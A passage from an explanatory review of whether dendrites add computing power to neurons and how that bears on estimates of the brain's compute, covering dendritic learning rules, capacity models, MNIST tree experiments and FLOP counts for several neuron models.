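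All these networks learned through backpropagation, which sends errors from the output back through the layers:

error in this layer = f′ × (Wᵀ · error in the next layer)

W holds the weights from this layer to the next, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and f′ is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function. The brain can't easily do this. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so the error would need a separate feedback pathway with matching weights. The error also arrives late, when the activity it refers to may have changed.

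*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026), a review, bases its case for dendrites on learning. Dendrites could keep a teaching signal apart from the ordinary input, so that each synapse can find the error within its own cell. The review points out that a neuron's resemblance to a deep network doesn't prove that dendrites are necessary, because deep networks already compute such functions with point neurons.

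One example is a rule that Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn proposed in 2014:

change in weight ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v*)] · r

Here r is the firing rate of the input, u is the voltage at the soma and φ converts voltage into a firing rate. The dendrite receives the ordinary input, and v* is the voltage the dendrite would produce at the soma on its own. Suppose the dendrite alone would make the cell fire ten times a second, and a teaching input to the soma raises this to 15. The difference is positive, so active synapses on the dendrite grow stronger. Learning stops when the dendrite alone can make the cell fire 15 times a second, and the cell then keeps firing at that rate without the teaching input.

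Other models represent the error directly as a voltage in the apical dendrite. Feedback from a higher area excites the dendrite, and local inhibition cancels the part of that feedback that the network already predicts, so the remaining voltage is the error. In both kinds of model, two or three compartments per neuron may be enough, and the dendrites don't have to do complicated calculations on their input.

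Such learning requires the dendrite and soma to carry different signals. Von Hünerbein and colleagues consider this well documented, citing the high rate of dendritic spikes in freely moving rats. The voltage imaging of mouse cortex makes it less certain, because soma and dendrites mostly shared their activity. The review also goes too far in calling dendritic compartments necessary for powerful local learning, since separate neurons could carry the errors, as they do in some of the models it covers. Hu and colleagues note that local learning methods have not yet matched backpropagation on large-scale language modelling or ImageNet, a large image-recognition test.

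### Attempts at larger scale

Several groups have tried dendritic units in deeper networks or on longer sequences. *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) reports that nonlinear branches made deep spiking networks more resistant to noise and better at learning from few examples. In *Dendritic Resonate-and-Fire Neuron for Effective and Efficient Long Sequence Modeling* (2025), each branch of the neuron responds to a different range of frequencies. *MMDEND* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2025) presents a spiking neuron with several branches and compartments, designed to model sequences.

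The language results mostly compare one spiking model with another. *SpikingSSMs* (2025) combines spiking neurons with a state-space model (the family that includes S4) in an arrangement inspired by dendrites. The model came close to the best state-space models on the Long Range Arena benchmark with about 90% sparsity, and outperformed earlier spiking models at language modelling. State-space models were already good at long sequences, so it is hard to tell how much the dendritic arrangement added.

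A few studies count operations. *Memory-DD* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent unit that multiplies its stored memory by a signal computed from new input, to imitate interactions between dendritic branches. On nine small forecasting tasks, the unit performed about as well as an LSTM while using half the parameters but only 27.7% fewer FLOPs, so a saving in parameters can overstate the saving in computation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that dendritic models have had too little testing on large public data sets such as ImageNet. A convincing test for language would train dendritic and ordinary models of several sizes with equal data, operations and tuning effort, but no one seems to have run one.

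Leading AI systems still rely almost entirely on simple units, and they outperform dendritic models on large vision and language tests, according to Hu and colleagues. A machine can therefore reach advanced abilities without dendrites, but dendrites may still contribute substantially in the brain, because a network can replace a branched unit with several simple ones. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, also multiplies signals together, so the network does more than compute weighted sums even though its units are simple.

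The comparison also depends on hardware. Graphics processors multiply large, dense grids of numbers quickly, which suits simple units, and Hu and colleagues caution that sparse activity may save little energy on them. A brain has to fit its connections into a limited space and use energy to send signals along them. Adding simple units may therefore be easy on a chip but take a lot of space and energy in a brain. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* examines this difference by comparing dendritic and point networks that use equal resources.

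## Whether dendrites add computing power

The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron doesn't show what the neuron can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what the supercomputer does. Some of a neuron's complexity could likewise be a side effect of its shape and chemistry, with no use to the brain.

The reverse inference can fail too, because a simple model may predict well without the neuron being simple. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, constructs an artificial neuron with six on-off inputs, three on each of two branches. Its probability of firing is

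P = 0.06 + 0.40 · (x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆)

A branch therefore contributes only when all three of its inputs are active. A model that gives each input a separate effect and adds them up captures 55% of the information that the inputs carry about the output. If an observer sees only a rough total for each branch, which can't distinguish two active inputs from three, an additive model captures 96% of the information that remains. It does so well because the rough totals lose more than four fifths of the original information, including most of what an additive model can't capture.

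This is a good objection to inferring from coarse recordings that neurons are simple. It is weaker against the simulation by Ujfalussy and colleagues, in which a single summing unit did well even though it received each synapse's spikes separately.

### The case for overhead

A neuron needs a large surface to hold thousands of synapses, and long branches to reach axons that pass at different places. Dendrites provide both in a small volume. Ten millimetres of dendrite 1 micrometre thick has a surface of about 31,000 square micrometres. A sphere with the same surface would be 100 micrometres across and have 67 times the volume.

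In a passive dendritic tree, distant signals shrink and neighbouring inputs interfere with each other. Active currents might exist mainly to correct these problems. Cash and Yuste (1999), in *Linear summation of excitatory inputs by CA1 pyramidal neurons*, tested pairs of excitatory inputs at many places on the dendrites of rat neurons in slices. Most pairs added linearly, partly because active currents offset the losses expected in a passive tree.

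Dendritic spines may help a neuron add its inputs linearly. Rodolfo Llinás and Dean Hillman proposed in 1969 that a spine's high electrical resistance makes its synapse deliver a nearly constant current, regardless of activity at neighbouring synapses. *Input transformation by dendritic spines of pyramidal neurons* reviews uncaging experiments that fit this idea. Inputs onto as many as 20 neighbouring spines added linearly until they triggered a dendritic spike, whereas inputs directly onto the dendrite's shaft produced a combined response smaller than the sum of their individual responses.

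On this view, the neuron uses elaborate machinery to behave like a point neuron. But inputs add linearly only until dendritic spikes begin, and Oviedo and Reyes found that larger barrages of input produced a combined response greater than the sum of the separate responses. An experiment with two modest inputs can't show how often the cell leaves this linear range.

The correction also seems incomplete in working circuits. In living mice, Cornejo and colleagues found that isolated synaptic signals shrank more on the way to the soma than a passive model predicted, the opposite of what full correction would produce. *Precise excitation-inhibition balance controls gain and timing in the hippocampus* found that, in slices, inputs spread over the dendrites of CA1 neurons produced a combined response smaller than the sum of their separate responses when inhibition accompanied them.

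One argument that dendrites do add computing power is based on energy. The group that recorded very high rates of dendritic spikes in freely moving rats suggested that these spikes could dominate neural tissue's energy use. Carlsmith reasons that, if so, the spikes must be important for something, because energy is scarce. However, they could be important for keeping distant synapses effective rather than for computation, and voltage imaging in mice has found far fewer local spikes.

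In *Dendrites: bug or feature?*, Häusser and Mel (2003) argue that compartments in the dendritic tree increase the neuron's computing power and help determine which synapses change during learning. Dendrites that evolved to reach axons could have acquired these functions later, so evidence that they solve a wiring problem doesn't rule out a computational role.

### How much a branched neuron can store

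One way to measure a neuron's power is to count the different input-output functions it could have. Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel did this in 2001 for cells that can change which axons connect to which dendritic branches. If all inputs add up in one place, the cell's function depends only on how many contacts each axon makes. If each branch has its own threshold, the function also depends on which contacts share a branch.

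For d axons and s synapses of equal strength, the number of distinct arrangements is

one summing unit: C(s + d − 1, s)

m branches with k synapses each: C(B + m − 1, m), where B = C(k + d − 1, k)

With four axons and four synapses, a single unit has 35 possible arrangements, while a cell with two branches of two synapses has 55. The gap is much wider with 1,000 axons and 10,000 synapses, where specifying the arrangement takes about 4,800 bits for a single unit and 47,000 bits for a cell with 100 branches.

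This tenfold gain is an upper limit, because two arrangements may produce the same output for every input that matters. The gain also depends on the cell's ability to rewire itself. Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda (2004), in *Cortical rewiring and information storage*, point out that synapses continue to form and disappear in the adult brain, so wiring could store memories, as synaptic strength does.

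Being able to compute many functions is useful to a neuron only if it can find one that suits its task. Dehghani gave six inputs three contacts each and divided the 18 contacts among three nonlinear subunits. When the grouping matched the pairs of inputs that interacted in the target function, the mean squared error was 0.031. With shuffled contacts it was 0.039, only slightly better than the 0.044 of a linear unit. Dehghani chose the matched grouping to suit the target, whereas a real neuron would have to find it.

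A stricter measure is the number of patterns a neuron can learn. In *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons* (2025), Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues gave random patterns of on-off inputs random labels, either "fire" or "stay silent". The neuron's capacity is the largest number of these patterns it can classify without error, divided by its number of synapses.

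In this model, all adjustable synapses are excitatory, and inhibition only sets the thresholds of the branches and soma. A point neuron can learn one pattern per synapse when half the inputs are active and half the patterns are labelled "fire". The branched neuron passes each branch total through a nonlinear function fitted to the slice recordings of Polsky, Mel and Schiller. With 999 synapses on 27 branches, it learned about 2,400 patterns, or about 2.4 per synapse. It also learned faster than the point neuron and tolerated more noise in its inputs and synapses.

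The advantage disappeared when the dendritic threshold was close to zero, because the branches' inputs stayed in the linear part of the function. At higher thresholds, the theoretical capacity rose well above what training achieved, but those calculations assume an unlimited number of branches and give only an upper bound. Lauditi and colleagues put the limit at 6 to 7 patterns per synapse for 30 to 100 branches. Their formula, 16 · √(log K) / π for K branches, gives those values with a base-10 logarithm but about 9 to 11 with a natural one.

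Random patterns make the mathematics easier but are unlike most of what a brain has to learn. The model also leaves out timing within a pattern, and it is given the correct answer every time. On image tasks, the branched neuron again did better than a linear one, but its error was around 40%, close to guessing, when it had to separate ten kinds of colour image into two arbitrary groups.

Some of a neuron's capacity may not require nonlinear branches. In 2022, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev, Michael London and a colleague studied a model in which each axon makes several contacts on the same neuron. Because of cable filtering, contacts near the cell body have fast effects and distant ones have slow effects, so the neuron can combine several versions of the same input. The model learned about three times as many precisely timed responses as an integrate-and-fire neuron. The model's dendrites were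 linear, and the gain came from having more time filters to choose from.

### Trees trained to classify images

*Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (Jones and Kording, 2020) tested a more deeply branched model. Each unit in the tree takes two inputs, adds them with adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. It passes its output to the next unit, until one number reaches the soma. An image of 1,024 pixels needs ten layers of units. In the larger versions, up to 32 copies of the tree receive the same image and feed one soma.

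Each task was to distinguish two classes of image, chosen because they were the hardest for a linear classifier to separate. The table gives average accuracy; guessing would score 50%. The fully connected network has about the same number of parameters as the 32 trees.

| Image set | Linear classifier | One tree | 32 trees | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
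| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 67.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 58.2% | 85.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 67.9% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 51.9% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| USPS (digits) | 83.6% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

The 32 trees, which together model one cell, nearly matched the fully connected network on most tasks. The 2022 follow-up reached a similar conclusion.

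The advantage over a point neuron is harder to judge. Jones and Kording divided the training images into ten sets, so each trial had roughly 1,000 images of the two MNIST digits, about as many as the pixels in each image. Their linear method, linear discriminant analysis, can perform poorly with so few examples. A fully connected network with only two hidden units reached 95.5% on the same digits. A point neuron trained like the trees might therefore have done better than 87.5%.

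The best results also required each input to make 32 contacts with the cell. Jones and Kording cite electron microscopy showing that an axon makes about four contacts with a neuron it connects to. Performance improved gradually as they added contacts, so a realistic number could still help, but by less than the table suggests.

### What a living cell could learn

A trained model shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that a real neuron could learn them. In Jones and Kording's model, a single tree with 1,024 inputs has 2,047 weights. Only about half belong to synapses, and the rest set how strongly one part of the tree drives the next. The training method adjusted all of them using the correct label for each image, but a real neuron might be able to change few of the connections between its branches.

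In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) trained a detailed pyramidal neuron model by changing only its synapses. They calculated how a small change in each synapse would affect the model's spikes, and derived a learning rule that uses spike timing and local voltage. With this rule, the model learned a nonlinear classification task even though the inputs did not start out in useful groups on the branches. It could exploit both stronger-than-linear and weaker-than-linear summation.

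A suitable synaptic rule can replace careful wiring, which makes dendritic learning more plausible. But the rule still needs a signal that indicates what the cell should have done. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that Purkinje cells could get this signal from climbing fibres, axons whose activity correlates with errors in movement. They consider error signals in cortical pyramidal cells more speculative.

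### Comparing networks with equal resources

Each nonlinear branch of a neuron resembles a point neuron, so a branched neuron is a small network. It may therefore outperform one point neuron without outperforming several. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares whole networks with the same number of parameters and operations, which is a fairer test.

In a fully connected layer of D point neurons with D inputs, there are D² weights. If each neuron instead has K branches, and every branch receives every input, the layer needs fewer neurons to use the same number:

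K · (D/√K)² = D²

With 16 branches per neuron, the layer has a quarter as many neurons. The experimenters made this change in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it on ImageNet. The branched networks were about as accurate as the original if they kept at least a quarter of its neurons. Removing 85% of the weights lowered accuracy overall, but branched and ordinary networks still performed similarly. Tests with a transformer and a speech-recognition network led to the same conclusion.

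Nonlinear branches therefore added little learning capacity for a given number of parameters. The researchers attribute earlier reports of greater capacity mostly to sparse connections and smaller dendritic units, which reduce redundancy. Poirazi is an author of both this study and the 2001 capacity calculation. The two findings are compatible because a neuron with several units can compute more functions even if those units are no more powerful than separate neurons.

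The savings in the branched networks came from reduced communication. A neuron with 16 branches computes 16 weighted sums, but combines them and sends out only one number. In a brain, a quarter as many neurons would mean a quarter as many long-distance axons. The study cites a 2021 estimate by William Levy and Victoria Calvert that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex.

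Local wiring shrinks less, because each remaining axon has to reach more synapses. If synapses lie at random points in a volume, the length of the shortest branching path through n of them grows roughly as n^(2/3). With K branches per neuron, the total length of axon in the layer then falls as K^(−1/6), so 16 branches would reduce it to about 63% of the length needed for point neurons.

This suggests a third position, that nonlinear dendrites are useful mainly because they let a brain do the same work with fewer cells and less signalling. It explains why dendrites could be valuable in a brain but offer little improvement on a benchmark that counts only parameters and accuracy. It also changes the conclusion of the overhead argument, since reducing the resources needed for wiring may be the benefit rather than a problem that active dendrites have to correct.

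However, the evidence comes from artificial networks whose units exchange steady numbers instead of spikes, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from detecting the order of inputs or remembering them for different lengths of time. The wiring estimate omits the resources needed to carry signals within the dendrites, because the researchers found too little biological data on them. Several of the researchers are inventors on patents related to the work.

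### Teaching one neuron a difficult task

The decisive experiment would be to teach a living neuron a task that no point neuron can do. Beniaguev, Segev and London suggested using their seven-layer network to teach a layer 5 cell a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith says that success would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models can, but reports that the computer scientist Paul Christiano is very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could perform such a task.

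The pairing task would be a cleaner test than digits, because a linear classifier can already distinguish many digits. In the pairing task, each input has its own group of synapses, and the neuron must fire for A with B and for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. A two-layer neuron can solve this task, but a point neuron with adjustable weights can get at most three of the four cases right.

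The experimenters would also need to train cells on the opposite pairing. Otherwise, a cell could pass the test without learning anything, just because A and B happened to share a branch. Spreading each group over several branches would let a cell learn either pairing by changing the strength of its synapses. If the cell succeeded, blocking its NMDA receptors after training would test whether dendritic amplification was responsible. Blocking them earlier could prevent learning, because many synapses need these receptors to change strength.

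XOR in human dendrites does not meet this test. The neuron did not have to learn the logical operation, and *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* notes that the operation came from a model.

If a cell learned both pairings, that would show that its dendrites can support a useful computation beyond a weighted sum. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the experiment might have lacked the right teaching signal or a chemical such as dopamine that influences learning in an intact brain.

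## From neuron models to brain compute estimates

An estimate of the brain's computation has to put a cost on dendrites, even though it is unsettled how much they add to what the brain can do. The usual method is to choose a model of one neuron, count its arithmetic and scale up:

brain total = FLOP per time step × time steps per second × number of neurons

Carlsmith uses 100 billion neurons, a round number about 16% above the best count. Here are five examples, in which 10¹⁵ means a 1 followed by 15 zeros:

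| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (keeps positive values, sets negative ones to zero) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 1,000 | About 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory units | 37,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
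| Seven-layer network | 18 million | 1,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 100 million, and the last two models imitate the same simulated cell about equally well.

The rows also cover different parts of the computation. The first three models start from an input that has already been added up, so their figures cover only computing whether the neuron fires. Carlsmith budgets for the synapses separately. The last two models receive the spikes at each synapse, so their figures include the synapses' computation.

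### The estimate from the seven-layer network

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs from its published code. The first layer has 128 channels, each with a weight for 1,278 inputs at 35 time steps, or 5.7 million weights. In each of the other six layers, 128 channels receive the outputs of the 128 channels below at 35 time steps, which adds another 3.4 million weights. The network can store its earlier outputs, so it uses each weight once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 18 million FLOP per millisecond, which Carlsmith rounds up to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, giving 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. The network's lead author told Carlsmith that the calculation looked about right.

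This total applies the compute estimate for a layer 5 pyramidal cell to every neuron. Applying it only to the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex would give 3 × 10²⁰.

Carlsmith found the result suggestive but not strong evidence for such a high figure, partly because it came from a single study that was unpublished at the time. But a closer fit, a finer time step or a more complete biophysical model could increase the compute required.

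Running the biophysical simulation would take far more computation. Carlsmith very loosely estimates 10¹³ FLOP/s per neuron and 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the brain, based mainly on a report that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation. Running time is a poor guide to the number of operations because it also depends on the hardware and software.

### A cheaper model of the same cell

Spieler and colleagues' parameter counts allow a rough calculation of the brain's compute, though they did not scale their model up to a brain. The Branch-ELM with 20 memory units has 8,104 parameters. If each one takes one multiplication and one addition 1,000 times a second, together they need 16 million FLOP/s. The model also keeps 4,500 synaptic traces, and decaying them takes another multiplication per trace at every step, or 4.5 million FLOP/s. The total is about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron and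 2 × 10¹⁸ for the brain.

The appendix to their paper implies a figure nearly twice as high. It lists 18.27 million FLOP per sample for the Branch-ELM but doesn't give the sample's length. Training samples lasted 500 milliseconds, and the LSTM's entry is consistent with that length, because 266 million FLOP is almost exactly two operations for each of the LSTM's 265,900 parameters at each of 500 steps. If the Branch-ELM's sample was also 500 milliseconds long, the model takes about 37,000 FLOP per millisecond, the figure in the table above.

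Most of this arithmetic is for the traces. The 3,604 parameters that aren't synaptic weights account for about 7,000 FLOP per millisecond, which leaves about 29,000 for the traces, or six to seven for each one.

Much of that computation is avoidable because all the traces fade with the same time constant of 5 milliseconds, so their sum on each branch fades at that rate too. A program could keep one running total per branch and change it by the synaptic weight whenever a spike arrives. The rest of the model would receive the same numbers, and the computation would fall to about 7 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron and 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Spieler and colleagues also expect that a more efficient implementation of the ELM could lower its FLOP count.

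To imitate the same cell, the seven-layer network therefore uses about 500 times as much arithmetic as the published Branch-ELM and about 2,500 times as much as this leaner version. Most of the 2 × 10²¹ figure comes from the choice of network rather than the neuron.

Memory estimates shift in the same direction. Giving every neuron its own seven-layer network would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ stored weights, although similar neurons might share many of them. Using a Branch-ELM for each neuron instead would take 8 × 10¹⁴ parameters, within the usual range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain. Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep up.

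### Choosing a baseline

A per-neuron multiplier means little unless it comes with the simpler model it refers to. These are the multipliers for the two dendritic models under three baselines:

| Baseline | FLOP/s per neuron | Multiplier for the seven-layer network | Multiplier for the Branch-ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, synapses not counted | 10⁴ | 1.8 million | 3,700 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, synapses not counted | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 15,000 | 30 |
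| Integrate-and-fire, all 1,278 inputs counted every millisecond | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 7,000 | 14 |

The last baseline is the point neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the same data, counted at two operations per parameter. It gives the fairest comparison, because all three models receive the same inputs and their operation counts include processing those inputs at every step. By this measure, imitating the simulated cell takes about 14 times as many operations as running a point neuron. The multipliers in the first row are so large partly because synaptic operations are counted for the dendritic models but not for the point neuron.

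### Counting by spike or by time step

Clock-driven counting counts operations for every synapse at every time step, while event-driven counting counts them only when a spike arrives. For example, if a neuron has 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, and each synapse update takes one addition, clock-driven counting with 1-millisecond steps gives 10 million FLOP/s and event-driven counting gives 10,000.

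Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. At one FLOP per spike, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Counting every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives, would give at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The assumed firing rates are low partly because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several older compute estimates used rates of around 100 a second, which alone could make those estimates 100 to 1,000 times too high.

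Event-driven counting works well when a neuron's behavior between spikes is predictable. The voltage of a passive point neuron decays along a known curve, so a program can apply all the decay at once when the next spike arrives. Some large simulations combine event-driven and step-by-step updates. A cortical simulator described in 2009 by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated its neurons at every step, but its synapses only when they received a spike.

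Event-driven counting would also reduce the computation the seven-layer network needs. Its inputs are ones and zeros, and even at the highest input rates only about 16 spikes arrive per millisecond. Adding up the weights for those spikes would replace the first layer's 5.7 million multiplications and additions with about 70,000 additions, cutting the network's total by roughly 60%. The later layers would still have to run every millisecond.

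Firing decisions raise the same question. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate assigns 1,200 FLOP to each decision, enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for 1 millisecond, and appears to count a decision only when the neuron fires. At one spike a second, 100 billion neurons would then need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the clock-driven total. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that computation could also be reduced by collecting a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then calculating which spikes it would have fired.

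Such shortcuts are harder to justify for active dendrites. After a spike arrives, NMDA current can keep changing a branch's voltage for tens of milliseconds, and a calcium spike can end without any new input. A program would have to either calculate these changes from a formula or keep updating the branch.

### The tree-structure argument

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's report, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. In the two-layer model and others like it, each branch applies one nonlinear function. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of these functions can't exceed the number of inputs.

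Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function takes 10. A point neuron then needs 1,000 FLOP to add its inputs and 10 for its output function, a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, the neuron still needs those 1,010 FLOP. It also needs 100 for the branches' functions and 10 to add their outputs, which brings the total to 1,120, only 11% more.

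In the extreme case, every input has its own nonlinear function. That takes 10,000 FLOP for the functions, 1,000 to add their outputs and 10 at the soma, or about 11 times as much as the point neuron. Carlsmith considers 10 FLOP generous for some nonlinear functions. If each function took only 1 FLOP, the total would be at most about twice that of the point neuron.

Without the tree, the amount of computation could grow much faster. If 1,000 units each received all 1,000 inputs, they would need a million additions. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020), Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at the AI company DeepMind, explains that distant parts of a dendritic tree cannot influence each other quickly. This rules out a neuron in which any synapse can communicate with any other and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of synapses.

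The argument assumes that each nonlinear function takes little compute and that signals don't pass through many of them in a row. It fits best if signals travel only towards the soma, but some spikes travel back into the dendrites. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter thought the argument still applied when the soma and dendrites influence each other, and that dendrites would probably add only a small constant factor. But he warned that very complicated local interactions could change this.

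A more serious difficulty is that the limit of 11 depends on charging for synapses and branches equally often. Suppose the same neuron has 100 branches and its synapses each receive one spike a second, so that one spike arrives per millisecond on average. The cost in FLOP per millisecond then depends on the counting rule:

| What is counted | Point neuron | Neuron with 100 branches | Multiplier |
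|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at every step | 1,010 | 2,110 | 2.1 |
| Synapses per spike, branches and soma at every step | 11 | 1,111 | 101 |
| Synapses and branches per spike, soma at every step | 11 | 23 | 2.1 |

In the second row, the multiplier far exceeds the supposed limit, even though the branched neuron needs about half as much computation as in the first row. The multiplier is large because the point neuron needs very little computation under event-driven counting. In the third row, recalculating a branch only when it receives a spike makes the multiplier small again, but this works only if the branch's output stays constant or changes predictably between spikes.

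Marblestone thought the seven-layer network might conflict with the tree-structure argument, and wanted to know how thoroughly its designers had searched for a smaller one. The Branch-ELM removes much of that conflict. Its multiplier of 14 under clock-driven counting is close to the limit of 11, and keeping one running total per branch would lower it to about six, even with every synapse counted at every step. The Branch-ELM isn't strictly a tree, because every branch total reaches all 40 hidden units, but with only 45 branches this adds little arithmetic.

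### How far experts disagree

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), Eliasmith guesses that dendritic nonlinearities might double the computation needed to simulate a brain. Eliasmith's group built SPAUN, a simulation of about 6.5 million neurons that performs simple perception and movement tasks. The group's models of attention needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and Eliasmith expected nonlinear dendrites to reduce the number greatly. A network with a third as many neurons, each needing twice the computation, would need less computation overall.

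The guess of a factor of two depends on the assumption that synapses account for nearly all the computation, because there are thousands of times more synapses than neurons. Pearlmutter made the same assumption when he called the computation for firing decisions negligible. But if a program updates each neuron 1,000 times a second and each synapse once a second or less, the more frequent neuron updates largely offset the greater number of synapses. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas gave Carlsmith a much wider range, suggesting that active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as a simple linear sum.

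Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, doubted that small multi-layer models settle the question. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019*, he calls such models a guess about what it takes to capture a neuron's response to realistic input. Modeling the simulated cell had already taken seven layers, and other features of real neurons might require many more. No one knows whether the number is closer to ten, which would be manageable, or to 500, which would not.

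Druckmann also pointed out that random input, with few tight clusters of spikes, may make a neuron unusually easy to imitate. This objection applies to both the Branch-ELM and the seven-layer network, since they learned from the same data. A model trained on more clustered input might need more branches or more memory units. That wouldn't necessarily require much more computation, though, because ten times as many hidden units would increase the leaner Branch-ELM's computation only about tenfold.

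Even so, Druckmann would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence needed large amounts of biophysical detail, and expects them to look more like giant networks of simple artificial neurons. The two views are compatible, because a model could perform a neuron's function without matching the neuron's response to every possible input.

### How published estimates treat dendrites

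Most of the older estimates that Carlsmith reviews multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate and assume a small fixed amount of computation for each spike. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, in various units, and include no separate computation for dendrites.

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil estimated an upper bound for simulating a person's brain by allowing 1,000 calculations per spike at each synapse to cover nonlinear interactions in the dendrites. With about 10¹⁶ spikes reaching synapses each second, the total was 10¹⁹ calculations a second. That spike count assumes that each of 10¹⁴ connections can be used again every 5 milliseconds, or 200 times a second. If the connections carried 0.1 to 1 spikes a second instead, the same allowance would give only 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

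In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, including possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. This is close to the total for the seven-layer network, but it came from a different calculation and combined several mechanisms, so the agreement doesn't confirm how much computation dendrites perform.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. For the three levels that participants at their workshop thought most plausible, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the neurons' electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ for their chemistry as well. The second figure is 10,000 times the first, but the increase can't all be attributed to dendrites, because the more detailed simulation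 changes other parts of the model too. Carlsmith also thinks the figure for spiking neurons is inconsistent with the method used for the other levels. It appears to assume 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps a second, which would give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁸.

Carlsmith's final estimate of the computation needed for firing decisions is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low end corresponds to one ReLU per neuron every 10 milliseconds. The middle value, 10¹⁵, comes from a model by Eugene Izhikevich that needs about as much computation as an integrate-and-fire neuron but reproduces more kinds of firing. The high end would allow a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, which Carlsmith considers more than enough for the brain's tasks.

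This estimate has no separate term for dendrites. Carlsmith kept the range below the compute needed to run the seven-layer network, based on the tree-structure argument, the success of simple models and the opinions of several experts. He lists the network as a reason the range might be too low, and says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed for firing decisions.

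The Branch-ELM falls between these positions. Applying its published form to every neuron would take about 40 times the compute at the top of Carlsmith's range. A version with one running total per branch, applied only to cortical neurons, would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range. But that figure leaves out neurons outside the cortex, and Carlsmith's range for firing decisions doesn't include synapses.

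Carlsmith's overall range, which includes synapses and learning, is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s after rounding. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. These probabilities cover any method of matching that performance, so they don't imply that a computer could simulate the brain's neurons with that much computation.

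### A comparison with AI training

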